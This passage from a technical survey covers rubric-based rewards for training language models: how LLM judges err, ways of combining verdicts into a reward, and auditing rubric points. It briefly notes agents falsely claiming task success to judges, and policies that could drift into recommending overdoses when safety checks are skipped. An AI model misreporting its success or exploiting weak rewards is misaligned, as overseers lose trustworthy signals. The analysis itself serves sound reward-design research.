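| One point, verdict only | 69.0% | 0.38 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| Whole list, reasons first | 69.9% | 0.40 | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| Whole list, verdict only | 61.0% | 0.22 | 63.4% | 0.27 |

With GPT-4.1, a true difference of 0.50 would shrink to 0.32 under the best setting and 0.13 under the worst. These cases are harder than average, because Pan and colleagues kept only points on which four judges had disagreed. The models that supplied the correct labels also checked points one at a time and gave reasons, so the labels may favour that format. In a sample of 160 cases, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

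This doesn't contradict the training results, because Pan and colleagues did not test a verdict followed by a critique, and their judges were larger than the 3B model that did better with the verdict first. Many current models reason before producing any visible output, so the order of verdict and critique should matter less for them.

### One point per call, or the whole list

Zhang and colleagues tried three changes, and the evidence is most consistently against putting the whole list in one call. This led to a higher score than separate calls in only six of 16 comparisons, and all six clear differences favoured separate calls. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, each method led to the higher score on two tests.

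The 3B judge degraded most, becoming more lenient at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and in the middle. On science prompts, its tie rate rose from 32.5% to 57.0% with one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% with the other, where a third of groups became uniform. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that a judge's verdict on one point can depend on the others in the list. They had judges check HealthBench answers against up to ten points, first one at a time and then all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of points, but all the verdicts on an answer matched in only 36% of cases. On ResearchQA, where judges gave graded scores, just shuffling the list changed at least one of Qwen3-14B's scores in about three quarters of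 cases.

They then trained judges to analyse each point in a list as they would if they saw it alone. For Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, this raised agreement between judging points in a list and judging them alone from 81.9% to 87.4%. Qwen3-32B showed no improvement.

However, training a judge to give the same verdicts on a whole list as it gives in separate calls does not necessarily make it more accurate. Before this training, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1's verdicts more often when it was given the whole list (77.3%) than when it was given one point at a time (72.9%). Training it to copy its separate verdicts lowered the whole-list figure to 73.1%. For Qwen3-32B, separate calls matched GPT-4.1 slightly more often than whole-list calls (83.0% against 81.5%). Related points can give a weak judge useful context, so separate calls are not always better.

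Grading all the points in a single call saves less money than the number of calls suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the judge. A request covering the whole list has a longer prompt and requires more output than a request for one point. Providers can also charge less for a repeated opening they have already processed, so it makes sense to put the conversation and answer before the point, as Zhang and colleagues' prompt does.

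### Missed violations in long lists

The same leniency appears with much longer lists. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. It repeated every call five times.

In one conversation, a parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI says that it is generally safe for short-term use and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together. In another case described by Liao and colleagues, an AI told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged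 illegal behaviour when it checked only the rule against doing so, but called it safe behaviour when it checked all the rules together.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on a whole set of rules differs from the verdict implied by checking each rule alone, where breaking one rule violates the set. Judges were inconsistent on 10–30% of conversations when given two rules and on 40–80% when given all 57.

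Part of that rise comes from the measure itself. If each separate check had a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, an answer that broke no rules would be wrongly flagged at least once 4% of the time with two rules and 68% of the time with 57. A judge that correctly passed the whole set would then count as inconsistent. The study has no ground-truth labels, so it can't show how often the separate verdict was right.

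The results for individual rules don't have this problem. Each judge gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings on between 65% and 79% of the rules, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules such as "Be creative", which are probably easy to fault in isolation. But judges also became more lenient on some rules that the Model Spec treats as absolute.

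When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before judging the whole set, their overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones. The individual verdicts themselves had changed, so using a program to combine them correctly would not fix the problem.

Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Ranking the rules by importance had similarly mixed results. Two other remedies worked better, though Liao and colleagues tested both on only one of the six judges, Gemma-4-31B:

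- Training it to match its own separate verdicts cut inconsistency on new conversations from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, and its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.
- Rewriting the rules also helped. Gemma-4-31B itself searched for conversations where the rules were ambiguous and revised the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent that had not been before, and made 4.0% inconsistent.

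Lists of points used for training are usually much shorter than 57 rules, and nobody has yet trained a policy with these more consistent judges. The results matter most for lists that have grown through repeated splitting, and for points about serious faults, which a lenient judge would leave unpunished.

### Is a frontier judge necessary?

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on the narrow task of checking citations. They built a long report on 25 subjects and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or citing a page on the wrong topic. For each of 624 claims with a citation, each model judged in separate calls whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the facts. Six models proposed the reference labels, two per claim, and a person reviewed all 1,248.

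The table gives agreement as Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | Source relevance, κ | Factual support, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
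| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and cost about a twenty-third as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus scored highest on factual support, but the differences between judges on F1, the paper's main measure, were within the margin of error. F1 combines the share of passed citations that deserved to pass with the share of deserving citations that passed. It is a poor guide here because 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so a judge that passed every source would have an F1 of 0.885 on relevance. That is higher than six of the eight models, although the judge's shrinkage factor would be zero.

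All eight judges were too strict about relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources. The wording of the question may partly explain this. It asked both whether the source covers the topic and whether it provides supporting information, so a judge could hardly answer it without considering factual support. Leung and colleagues identify this overlap as the most common cause of disagreement about relevance. A more atomic question, asking only whether the source covers the topic, might have helped more than a better judge.

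On factual support, the judges rejected at least 86% of each type of altered claim. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge, rejected 47%, so it would withhold the reward for almost half of the properly supported claims. The benchmark uses only one document, two of the eight judges also helped propose the labels, and the study didn't train a policy.

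Cheap judges do worse when the evidence is long and misleading. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, using 1,019 records, some of them 100 steps long. Judges often accepted an agent's claim of success when the agent had failed. On the 284 hardest records, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The most reliable models were too expensive for large-scale use, and affordable open models were far behind. However, two open judges that Sun and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples matched commercial judges at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost of frontier models.

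Pan and colleagues also found that a judge's price and reputation don't reliably predict its accuracy. On their hardest cases, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4.1 and 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But very small judges are too inaccurate to justify the savings. Even on the easier cases, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 65.2%, a shrinkage factor of 0.30.

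### A default setting

A sensible default is a mid-priced model that reasons before answering yes or no, with one point per call. Yes-or-no verdicts suit atomic points, and their α and β are easy to estimate from a labelled sample of answers, which should come from the policy itself. If a point concerns length, order or format, a program should check it where possible. Pan and colleagues found that three of the four judges they analysed were less accurate on points about format structure than on points overall, though the gap exceeded two percentage points only for GPT-4o.

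There are good reasons to depart from this:

- **Many ties remain.** If the judge is at least as capable as GPT-OSS-20B and the points allow degrees, a 0–10 rating is worth trying.
- **The judge is very small and does not reason well.** Asking for the verdict before the critique is then probably better.
- **Separate calls cost too much.** A strong judge can take a short list in one call, preferably in a different order each time. Points about serious faults should keep their own calls.
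- **The point is rare.** False passes do most harm here, so a stricter instruction may help. Zhang and colleagues wrote one that counts a condition as met only if it is "directly observable in the response", but they used it to test how stable the verdicts were, not to train a policy.
- **The evidence is long, or the judge often errs on points that matter.** This is where a frontier judge, or a judge trained for the task, is most likely to repay its cost. Adding more judges may help less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

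## Combining verdicts into one reward

Adding up verdicts discards information even when every verdict is correct. The original five-point ice list, with equal weights, can be used to score a new answer, E (not the E used earlier to show how to split a "because"). This answer says that ice is less dense than water, that water expands on freezing, and that about nine tenths of floating ice lies below the surface, so it meets points 1, 2 and 5. Answer C meets points 1, 2 and 3. Both score 0.6, although C explains the expansion and E only adds a fact about icebergs.

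The mean reward of the five answers is 0.68, and C and E both get an advantage of −0.39. Training makes both answers less likely to the same degree, including C's correct sentence about the lattice. The summed reward doesn't show which points an answer met or which sentences met them. Most remedies recover only which points were met.

### Changing the weights

The simplest remedy is to give important points more weight. With weights of 5, 2, 4, 1 and 1, C scores 11/13, or 0.85, and E scores 8/13, or 0.62. Weighting needs no extra judge calls, but someone has to choose the weights, and other answers can still tie. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would give all 32 possible sets of verdicts different scores, but the heaviest point would outweigh the other four together.

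Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, argue that fixed weights confuse how much a point matters to people with how useful it is for training the current policy. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights but rescales them for each answer group:

wₖ′ = wₖcₖ

Here cₖ is the contrast on point k, meaning how much the verdicts on it differ within the group. A related method, DIVA, gives each point a graded score and weights the point by the variance of those scores across the answers. Both methods reuse verdicts the judge has already given, so they need almost no extra computation.

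Neither would necessarily separate C from E. Three of the five answers meet point 3 and two meet point 5, so the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both points. If the weights depend only on variance, C and E still tie. All five answers meet points 1 and 2, so these get a weight of zero, but they made no difference to the comparison anyway. Variance weights only redistribute influence among the points that already divide the group, in favour of the most evenly split ones. (Whitened weights do the opposite and favour points with little variance.)

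The measured gains are small. Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than an ordinary weighted sum, while DIVA scored 0.7 points lower on the list-weighted score. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.8 points for POW3R on a different set of medical and science benchmarks.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

A judge that writes "true" may have been nearly certain or almost undecided. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, keep that difference by replacing each verdict in the weighted average with a margin:

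dₖ = pₖ(true) − pₖ(false)

The two terms are the probabilities that the judge gives to the words "true" and "false" where it writes its verdict. Suppose the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.97 for C on point 3 and 0.80 for E on point 5, with the remainder going to "false". The margins are then 0.94 and 0.60. If the other margins are equal, C scores higher.

One of their comparisons suggests how much ties can lower a judge's accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini wrote lists and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them. On average over ten tests, the judge chose the right answer 71.3% of the time when it compared two answers directly, but 42.1% when it scored each one separately. Guessing would do better than 42.1%, so ties probably counted as errors.

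Like Rubric-ARM, Rubric-Arrow alternates between training a list writer and a judge on human-ranked pairs of answers, but its judge scores each answer separately, several times. The judge earns a reward each time it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average. Long or repetitive lists also lower the list writer's reward. Jiang and colleagues report a 3.0% advantage over strong baselines for the whole system, so it is unclear how much of that comes from using probabilities.

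Probabilities are risky with GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between answers. Suppose four equally good answers meet a single point, with margins of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.94. Yes-or-no verdicts would tie all four, and the policy would correctly learn nothing. With margins, the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it alone had missed the point. The method also needs a judge whose token probabilities are available, which rules out some commercial models. And if the judge reasons at length before its verdict, the probability it gives "true" may be close to 1, which leaves little to distinguish the answers.

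### Vetoes for serious faults

Under the weighted sum, good points can pay for a bad one. An answer that meets all five desirable points and commits a fault of weight −1 scores 0.8, which beats a faultless answer that meets three points. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, prevent this with a veto. They train a model that answers questions about images, and their reward has roughly this form:

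r = v × (0.5 × answer + 0.5 × Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ)

"Answer" is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover only the desirable points. The factor v is 0 if the judge finds that the response made one of the listed mistakes, and 1 otherwise. A judge call that fails for technical reasons doesn't trigger the veto.

With a veto, one wrong verdict can reduce the whole reward to zero. If a list has three such faults and the judge wrongly reports each of them 5% of the time, independently, 14% of faultless answers get no reward. A veto also gives all faulty answers the same reward, so when every answer in a group commits the fault, the reward doesn't show which answer was otherwise better. Adding the evaluation points to a reward for correct answers raised the average on four tests from 66.25 to 67.74, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the veto from that of the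 points.

### One rating for the whole list

A developer can let the judge combine the verdicts instead of using a formula. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does this to avoid a separate call for each point. It writes the score as S = J(x, y; R), where the judge J reads the prompt x, the answer y and the whole list R, and returns a single number. A judge can also give the lattice more weight than the iceberg because it matters more to the question, which may be one reason this kind of rating did best for Gunjal and colleagues.

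*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) analyses when separate verdicts are better than one overall judgement. Averaging K verdicts with independent errors divides the variance due to noise by K. But averaging also gives partial credit, which biases the reward when an answer should fail as a whole. A medical answer that meets eight of ten points but recommends a fatal dose would get 0.8, while an ideal overall judgement would give it 0. Separate verdicts are guaranteed to improve the training signal only if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. Entirely correct answers don't have this bias, and for them separate verdicts help as long as the judge recognises a met point at least as reliably as it recognises a correct answer.

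An overall rating doesn't show which points the answer met, so a bad rating is hard to diagnose. It also rules out the methods in the rest of this section, which all start from separate verdicts.

### Difficulty and discrimination

In an examination, a correct answer to a hard question says more about a strong candidate than a correct answer to an easy one. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use, turns this idea into a model. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to evaluation points and call the result Rubric Response Theory (RRT). They assume that each answer has a single underlying quality z, and that the probability of meeting point j is

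Pⱼ = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the point. The discrimination aⱼ sets how steeply the chance rises around that quality. If both are 1, an answer of quality 0 meets the point 16% of the time, and one of quality 2 meets it 84% of the time.

The reward is the value of z that best explains the answer's verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around 0. To find it, RRT tries out a value of z and adds up how strongly each verdict pulls the estimate up or down. With u = aⱼ(z − bⱼ), and φ for the normal density, the pulls are:

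- **Point met:** +aⱼφ(u) / Φ(u)
- **Point missed:** −aⱼφ(u) / (1 − Φ(u))

The starting assumption adds a pull of −z/σ² towards 0, where σ² is the assumed variance of quality. The reward is the value of z at which this pull and the pulls from the verdicts sum to zero. Meeting a point that the answer was unlikely to meet under the model pulls z strongly upwards, and missing one that it was likely to meet pulls z strongly downwards.

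C and E differ only on points 3 and 5. Suppose both points have a discrimination of 1, but point 3 has a difficulty of 0 and point 5 has a difficulty of 1, because fewer answers mention how much of the ice is under water.

| Quality tried | C: meets 3, misses 5 | E: misses 3, meets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 − 0.29 = +0.51 | −0.80 + 1.53 = +0.73 |
| 1 | 0.29 − 0.80 = −0.51 | −1.53 + 0.80 = −0.73 |

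E's verdicts pull the estimate up more strongly than C's at quality 0, where meeting the harder point is a surprise, and down more strongly at quality 1, where missing the easier point is a surprise. The two answers are level at 0.5, halfway between the difficulties. E therefore ranks higher if the other verdicts and the starting assumption keep the estimate below 0.5, and C ranks higher if they push it above 0.5.

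To complete the example, suppose points 1 and 2 have a difficulty of −1, point 4 has a difficulty of 1, all three again have a discrimination of 1, and σ² is 1. C then gets a reward of 0.26 and E gets 0.29. If both answers had also met point 4, C would get 0.80 and E would get 0.76.

So RRT breaks the original tie in favour of the answer with the iceberg fact, because few answers contain that fact. The formula doesn't account for whether the fact helps explain why ice floats, and it doesn't use the human weights.

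Meeting an additional point always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same, so A can never fall below B. Changing the difficulties can swap two answers only if each meets a point the other misses. With the logistic curve, which is more common in item response theory, the ranking would depend only on the total discrimination of the points an answer meets, so C and E would still tie. In tests with every discrimination set to 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of medical answer pairs and 39.3% of science answer pairs in which both answers met the same number of points. It never reversed the order of two answers that met different numbers of points.

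A small network predicts each point's difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the prompt and the point, so RRT can handle new lists of points. After each training step, the method estimates the quality of the new answers, then adjusts the network to better predict the verdicts on them. Wording predicts difficulty only moderately well: the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was between 0.38 and 0.48 on the four datasets.

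### Choosing which points to judge

The same model estimates how much the judge's next verdict is likely to reveal. This quantity is the Fisher information:

Iⱼ(z) = aⱼ²φ(u)² / [Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)]

A verdict gives the most information when the answer has an even chance of meeting the point. With a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.64 at a probability of 50%, 0.34 at 10% and 0.07 at 1% or 99%. For an answer of quality 0, a verdict on point 3 gives 0.64 and one on point 5 gives 0.44, so the judge should check point 3, on the lattice, first.

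Yazdani and colleagues also prove that, if the model is right, no way of turning verdicts into a single number detects a small change in quality more reliably than the sum of their pulls. Once two points differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights matches that reliability at every level of quality.

To save judge calls, RRT adds up the information each unjudged point would provide about the answers in a group. The judge then checks every answer in the group against the most informative point. RRT updates its quality estimates and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

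In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B was the policy and GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts with reasoning turned off. The table shows the percentage of the available weight that the trained policies' answers earned, averaged over four datasets from medicine, science and general tasks. All scores use the lists' own weights, whichever reward the policy was trained on.

| Reward in training | Points judged | Score |
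|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | All | 73.8 |
| DIVA | All | 73.1 |
| POW3R | All | 74.7 |
| RRT, network fixed | All | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated | All | 75.5 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.4 |
| RRT, network fixed | Random half | 73.2 |
| RRT, network fixed | Most informative half | 73.9 |

With full judging, RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points on average, and by the same margin when every evaluation point counted equally. The gain was concentrated on evaluation points that the untrained policy often missed. RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in each of the medium, hard and very hard bands for medicine and science. Its answers were also shorter. On the outside benchmarks HealthBench and ResearchQA, its lead was only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

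The 1.7-point gain may not be dependable. On a metric that counts every evaluation point equally, RRT scored 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

RRT beat the weighted sum only when it used parameters predicted from the text, so the inference alone does not explain the gain either. When the researchers took difficulties from observed pass rates and fixed every discrimination at 1, RRT scored 73.8 or 73.9, the same as the weighted sum.

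With half the evaluation points judged, RRT scored within 0.1 of the weighted sum with full judging. This cut judge requests by 49% on medical and science prompts, and training step time by 24% to 29%. The comparison overstates the benefit of selecting informative points, though, because RRT scored 73.2 with a random half. Choosing the informative half raised the score to 73.9, still 1.3 below RRT with full judging. Judging 80% of the evaluation points looks safer, with a score of 74.9.

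### One quality or several?

RRT assumes that the chance of meeting each point rises with the same underlying quality. It also assumes that once this quality is known, the verdict on one point gives no further information about another. A list can violate either assumption. If someone added "uses no more than 40 words" to the ice list, A would be the most likely to fail it and D the most likely to pass. The model can't represent a point that better answers meet less often, because it requires every discrimination to be positive. It can only set that point's discrimination close to zero, which removes the reward for brevity.

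Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring how much the verdicts on two points still depended on each other after controlling for quality. The fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence. Most of the remaining dependence was between points with similar wording. Among pairs with the least similar wording, the share with leftover dependence was within 0.7 percentage points of the share expected by chance. This suggests that duplicates are the main problem on these lists, and RRT, like the weighted sum, counts them more than once.

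In another test, which was less favourable to RRT, they hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. When one answer met the hidden point and another missed it, RRT's prediction was higher for the answer that met it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple average of the other verdicts did equally well. A single underlying quality therefore only weakly predicts whether an answer meets a given point. RRT did better than the simple average only when the predictions also had to rank different points by difficulty, scoring 79.5% against 69.3%.

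Anyone who wants to use RRT can roughly check each point on their list by comparing how often it is met by answers that do well on the rest of the list and by answers that do badly. A point that the better answers meet less often belongs outside the model, as a separate reward or a limit that a program enforces.

The two methods also differ in how well they tolerate the judge's errors. When GPT-5.5 judged the same answers again, RRT with parameters fitted to each list kept the order stable for 5.4 percentage points more of the answer pairs than the weighted sum did. In simulations, RRT was also more robust to errors confined to a few points, but slightly less robust when errors were spread evenly over all points or when the judge was lenient towards long answers, which is a common fault. False passes are particularly dangerous on points that are rarely passed. At a pass probability of 10%,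 a pass pulls the estimate nine times as hard as a miss, and almost half the passes on such a point can be false, as the previous section showed.

### Crediting the right part of an answer

All the methods so far still give every token in an answer the same advantage. The weighted sum makes it easy to see what that loses, because an answer's distance from the group's mean reward is the sum of a separate credit for each point:

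Aᵢⱼ = wⱼ(zᵢⱼ − mean(zⱼ)) / Σ w

The credit is positive if the answer meets a point that others in the group miss, and negative if it misses one that others meet. The credits for C and E in the group of five are as follows.

| Point | Credit for C | Credit for E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, lattice | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| 4, displacement | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 5, nine tenths | −0.08 | +0.12 |
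| Total | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Ordinary training uses only the totals, so it discourages C's sentence about the lattice even though that sentence earned positive credit. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of conflict, in which the total and the credit for at least one point have opposite signs, in 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of science answers.

Their method, CoCA, directs each point's credit to the relevant tokens. It runs the policy over its own answer twice, once as usual and once with the text of the point added to the prompt, and measures how much the prediction of the next word changes at each position. Tokens with larger changes are probably more relevant to the point, so they get more of the credit. The average credit per token and the sign of the credit stay the same. C's lattice sentence would therefore receive most of the +0.08. A missed point has no sentence of its own, so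 the negative credit goes mainly to the tokens where adding the point to the prompt changes the prediction most.

CoCA does this only for the two points with the largest credits in each answer, and spreads the rest evenly. This limits the extra work to two passes of the policy over each answer. Doing it for every point raised the averages by only another 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science.

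Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and tested it on seven medical and science benchmarks. The average score was 55.3 before training, 60.3 after training with an ordinary weighted sum and 64.5 after training with CoCA. On HealthBench, CoCA raised the score from 47.5 to 54.3. In medicine, the policy trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the points it had missed before training, compared with 36.7% for the weighted sum. It also lost fewer of the points it had already met.

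Two more runs show that it matters where credit is placed. Shuffling the token weights within each answer lowered the average to 53.1, below the untrained model's, while using the same token weights for all points gave 61.7. However, the setting that controls how tightly CoCA concentrates credit differed between medicine and science, and the chosen values were those with the best benchmark averages, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

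In the same experiments, training the policy to write without seeing the list as it would after seeing it lowered the average to 50.4. This training pushes the policy towards every change the list makes to its predictions, whether or not the change helps an answer meet the points.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, look for the responsible words inside the judge instead. When the judge decides that an answer meets a point, their method calculates how sensitive the probability of that verdict is to each token in the answer. If eₜ is the vector that represents token t inside the judge, and gₜ is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to it, the token's score is

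bₜ = gₜ · eₜ

A softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the point's weight. Training credits each token with its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it. Padding at the end of an answer gets almost no credit, but padding before a useful sentence gets the credit for that sentence.

This requires access to the judge's weights, but the judge can be small. In most of the experiments it was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO scored 39.5 on HealthBench and Grad2Reward scored 44.5. Using a judge with 30 billion parameters raised Grad2Reward's score only to 45.9. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO scored 47.8 and Grad2Reward scored 51.1. On two medical datasets, Grad2Reward needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps to reach the level of ordinary GRPO.

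The choice of formula seems to matter. Distributing the reward according to gradient size alone led to HealthBench scores of 38.0 and 38.7, slightly below the 39.5 reported for ordinary GRPO. The paper presents these scores as improvements on ordinary GRPO, but the baseline it uses for that comparison, 32.2, is the same as the score it gives elsewhere for the untrained model.

*V-Rubrics* uses a cruder method, in which the judge quotes the sentence that supports each verdict and all the text up to the end of that sentence shares the credit. Combining this with a separate comparison across the group for each point raised the average from 67.74 to 68.04, a much smaller gain than CoCA's. Tian and colleagues call this way of assigning credit a coarse heuristic, because early tokens can receive credit for many later sentences.

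### When importance should come first

Weighting points by how well they separate answers is reasonable for ordinary content, but it can give far too little weight to a safety point that the policy rarely breaks. Suppose a medical list includes "does not recommend more than the maximum dose", and one answer in a group of eight breaks it. The variance of the verdicts on that point is 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a point that half the answers meet. If variance alone sets the weights, the dangerous answer loses 0.11 for the overdose but gains 0.25 by meeting one more ordinary point than its rivals, so it ranks above safe answers.

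POW3R starts from human weights, which reduces this risk if the weight on the safety point is high enough. In RRT, breaking a point that 99% of answers at that level meet is unexpected, so with a discrimination of 1 it lowers the estimate by 2.7, far more than any verdict on points 3 and 5 in the ice example. But the size of the drop depends on the discrimination, which reflects how well the point agrees with the rest of the list. If thorough answers recommend overdoses about as often as poor ones, the discrimination will be close to zero and recommending an overdose will hardly lower the estimate.

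Choosing points by their information can also neglect safety checks that answers rarely fail. At a pass rate of 99%, the safety point provides about a ninth as much information as an evenly split point with the same discrimination, so a judge on a reduced budget would seldom check it. A policy could then begin recommending overdoses without losing any reward. Points like this should be exempt from the selection so that the judge checks them for every answer.

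A criterion's importance should outrank its discrimination whenever an answer's other merits can't make up for failing it. Such a criterion should have a veto or a large fixed weight that the current group's statistics can't reduce. Because false alarms do so much harm under a veto, it is worth having the judge confirm each violation in a second call, which adds very few calls for a fault that occurs in 1% of answers.

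*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents that use software tools. It scores an agent on the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and its helpfulness. Some criteria are non-negotiable, and breaking one gives the whole category a penalty score, even if the agent meets all the others. Programs check every criterion except refusals, so false alarms should be less common than with a language model judge. On Qwen3-8B, training lowered the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. Accuracy in calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the non-negotiable criteria contributed.

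No weight can help if no answer in the group breaks the rule. When 1% of answers break it, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. Changing the prompts then helps more than changing the formula. In the training set of Loye and colleagues, 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks were harmful ones, which give the policy many more chances to go wrong than ordinary requests would. Another 118 were harmless, so that the policy would not learn to refuse everything.

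Developers can also let the training weights change but keep the human weights for evaluation, as Tyagi and colleagues do. Otherwise a policy could appear to improve only because the points it neglects now count for less.

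## Testing the points before training

An audit before training can catch many faulty points, and it costs far less than a failed training run. It needs a fixed sample of prompts, each with its list of points and several answers from the policy about to be trained. With 100 prompts, eight answers per prompt and ten points per list, the judge gives 8,000 verdicts in one pass, or 40,000 if it judges everything five times.

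The test answers should vary in quality. For lists that score code changes, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) used the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring attempts at each of 100 tasks, plus the reference solution. Outside answers like these help test whether a point separates good answers from bad, but tie rates and pass rates should be measured only on the policy's own answers. Holding back some prompts for a final check also helps, because a writer who keeps revising a list against the same answers will eventually overfit the list to them.

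Two people should read a few lists of points before anyone calculates anything. The auditors in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, check whether a list matches the ability it should measure and covers the main conditions for success, and whether the judge can see the evidence each point needs.

### Pass rates

The first step is to calculate the share of answers that pass each point. If every answer passes a point, or none does, someone should read a few of the verdicts, because a 100% pass rate can mean that the point is trivial, that the policy has mastered it, or that the judge passes everything.

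The same table of verdicts shows several other faults. *SERPO* (2026), a method that revises its points during training, checks rejected points for nearly constant verdicts, bad answers that outscore good ones, many missing grades and a correlation with answer length.

Missing verdicts should be counted separately, because replacing them with a default verdict hides the problem. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) excluded one judge because a program couldn't read 33 of its 612 outputs, even though the judge usually chose the right answer. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the software recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and nobody could later tell how many verdicts had been unreadable.

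### Overlap between points

Two points that always get the same verdict may be duplicates, but eight answers are often too few to tell. Two unrelated points that each have a 90% pass rate get matching verdicts on all eight answers 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% of the time if each has a 50% pass rate.

A more direct test is to write an answer that meets one point and fails the other. This test can still miss overlap in the knowledge behind two points. For example, the first two points of the original ice list nearly duplicate each other, but an answer can meet one and fail the other by saying that ice is less dense than water without mentioning expansion. *SERPO* also looks for negative points that only restate missing content. If a list rewards "mentions the maximum dose" and penalises "fails to mention the maximum dose", an answer that leaves out the dose is marked down twice for the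 same omission.

### Agreement with people or a stronger judge

Next, people should label a sample of the judged answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of failing answers as well as passing ones, because the false-pass rate α is estimated only from the failing ones. If α is really 10%, an estimate from 50 failing answers will usually fall between about 2% and 18%.

*Thomson* recommends that experts label cases independently before discussing them, starting with a trial batch of varied and difficult ones. A neutral expert settles any deadlock. If experts still can't agree on what a point means, an LLM judge is unlikely to apply it consistently.

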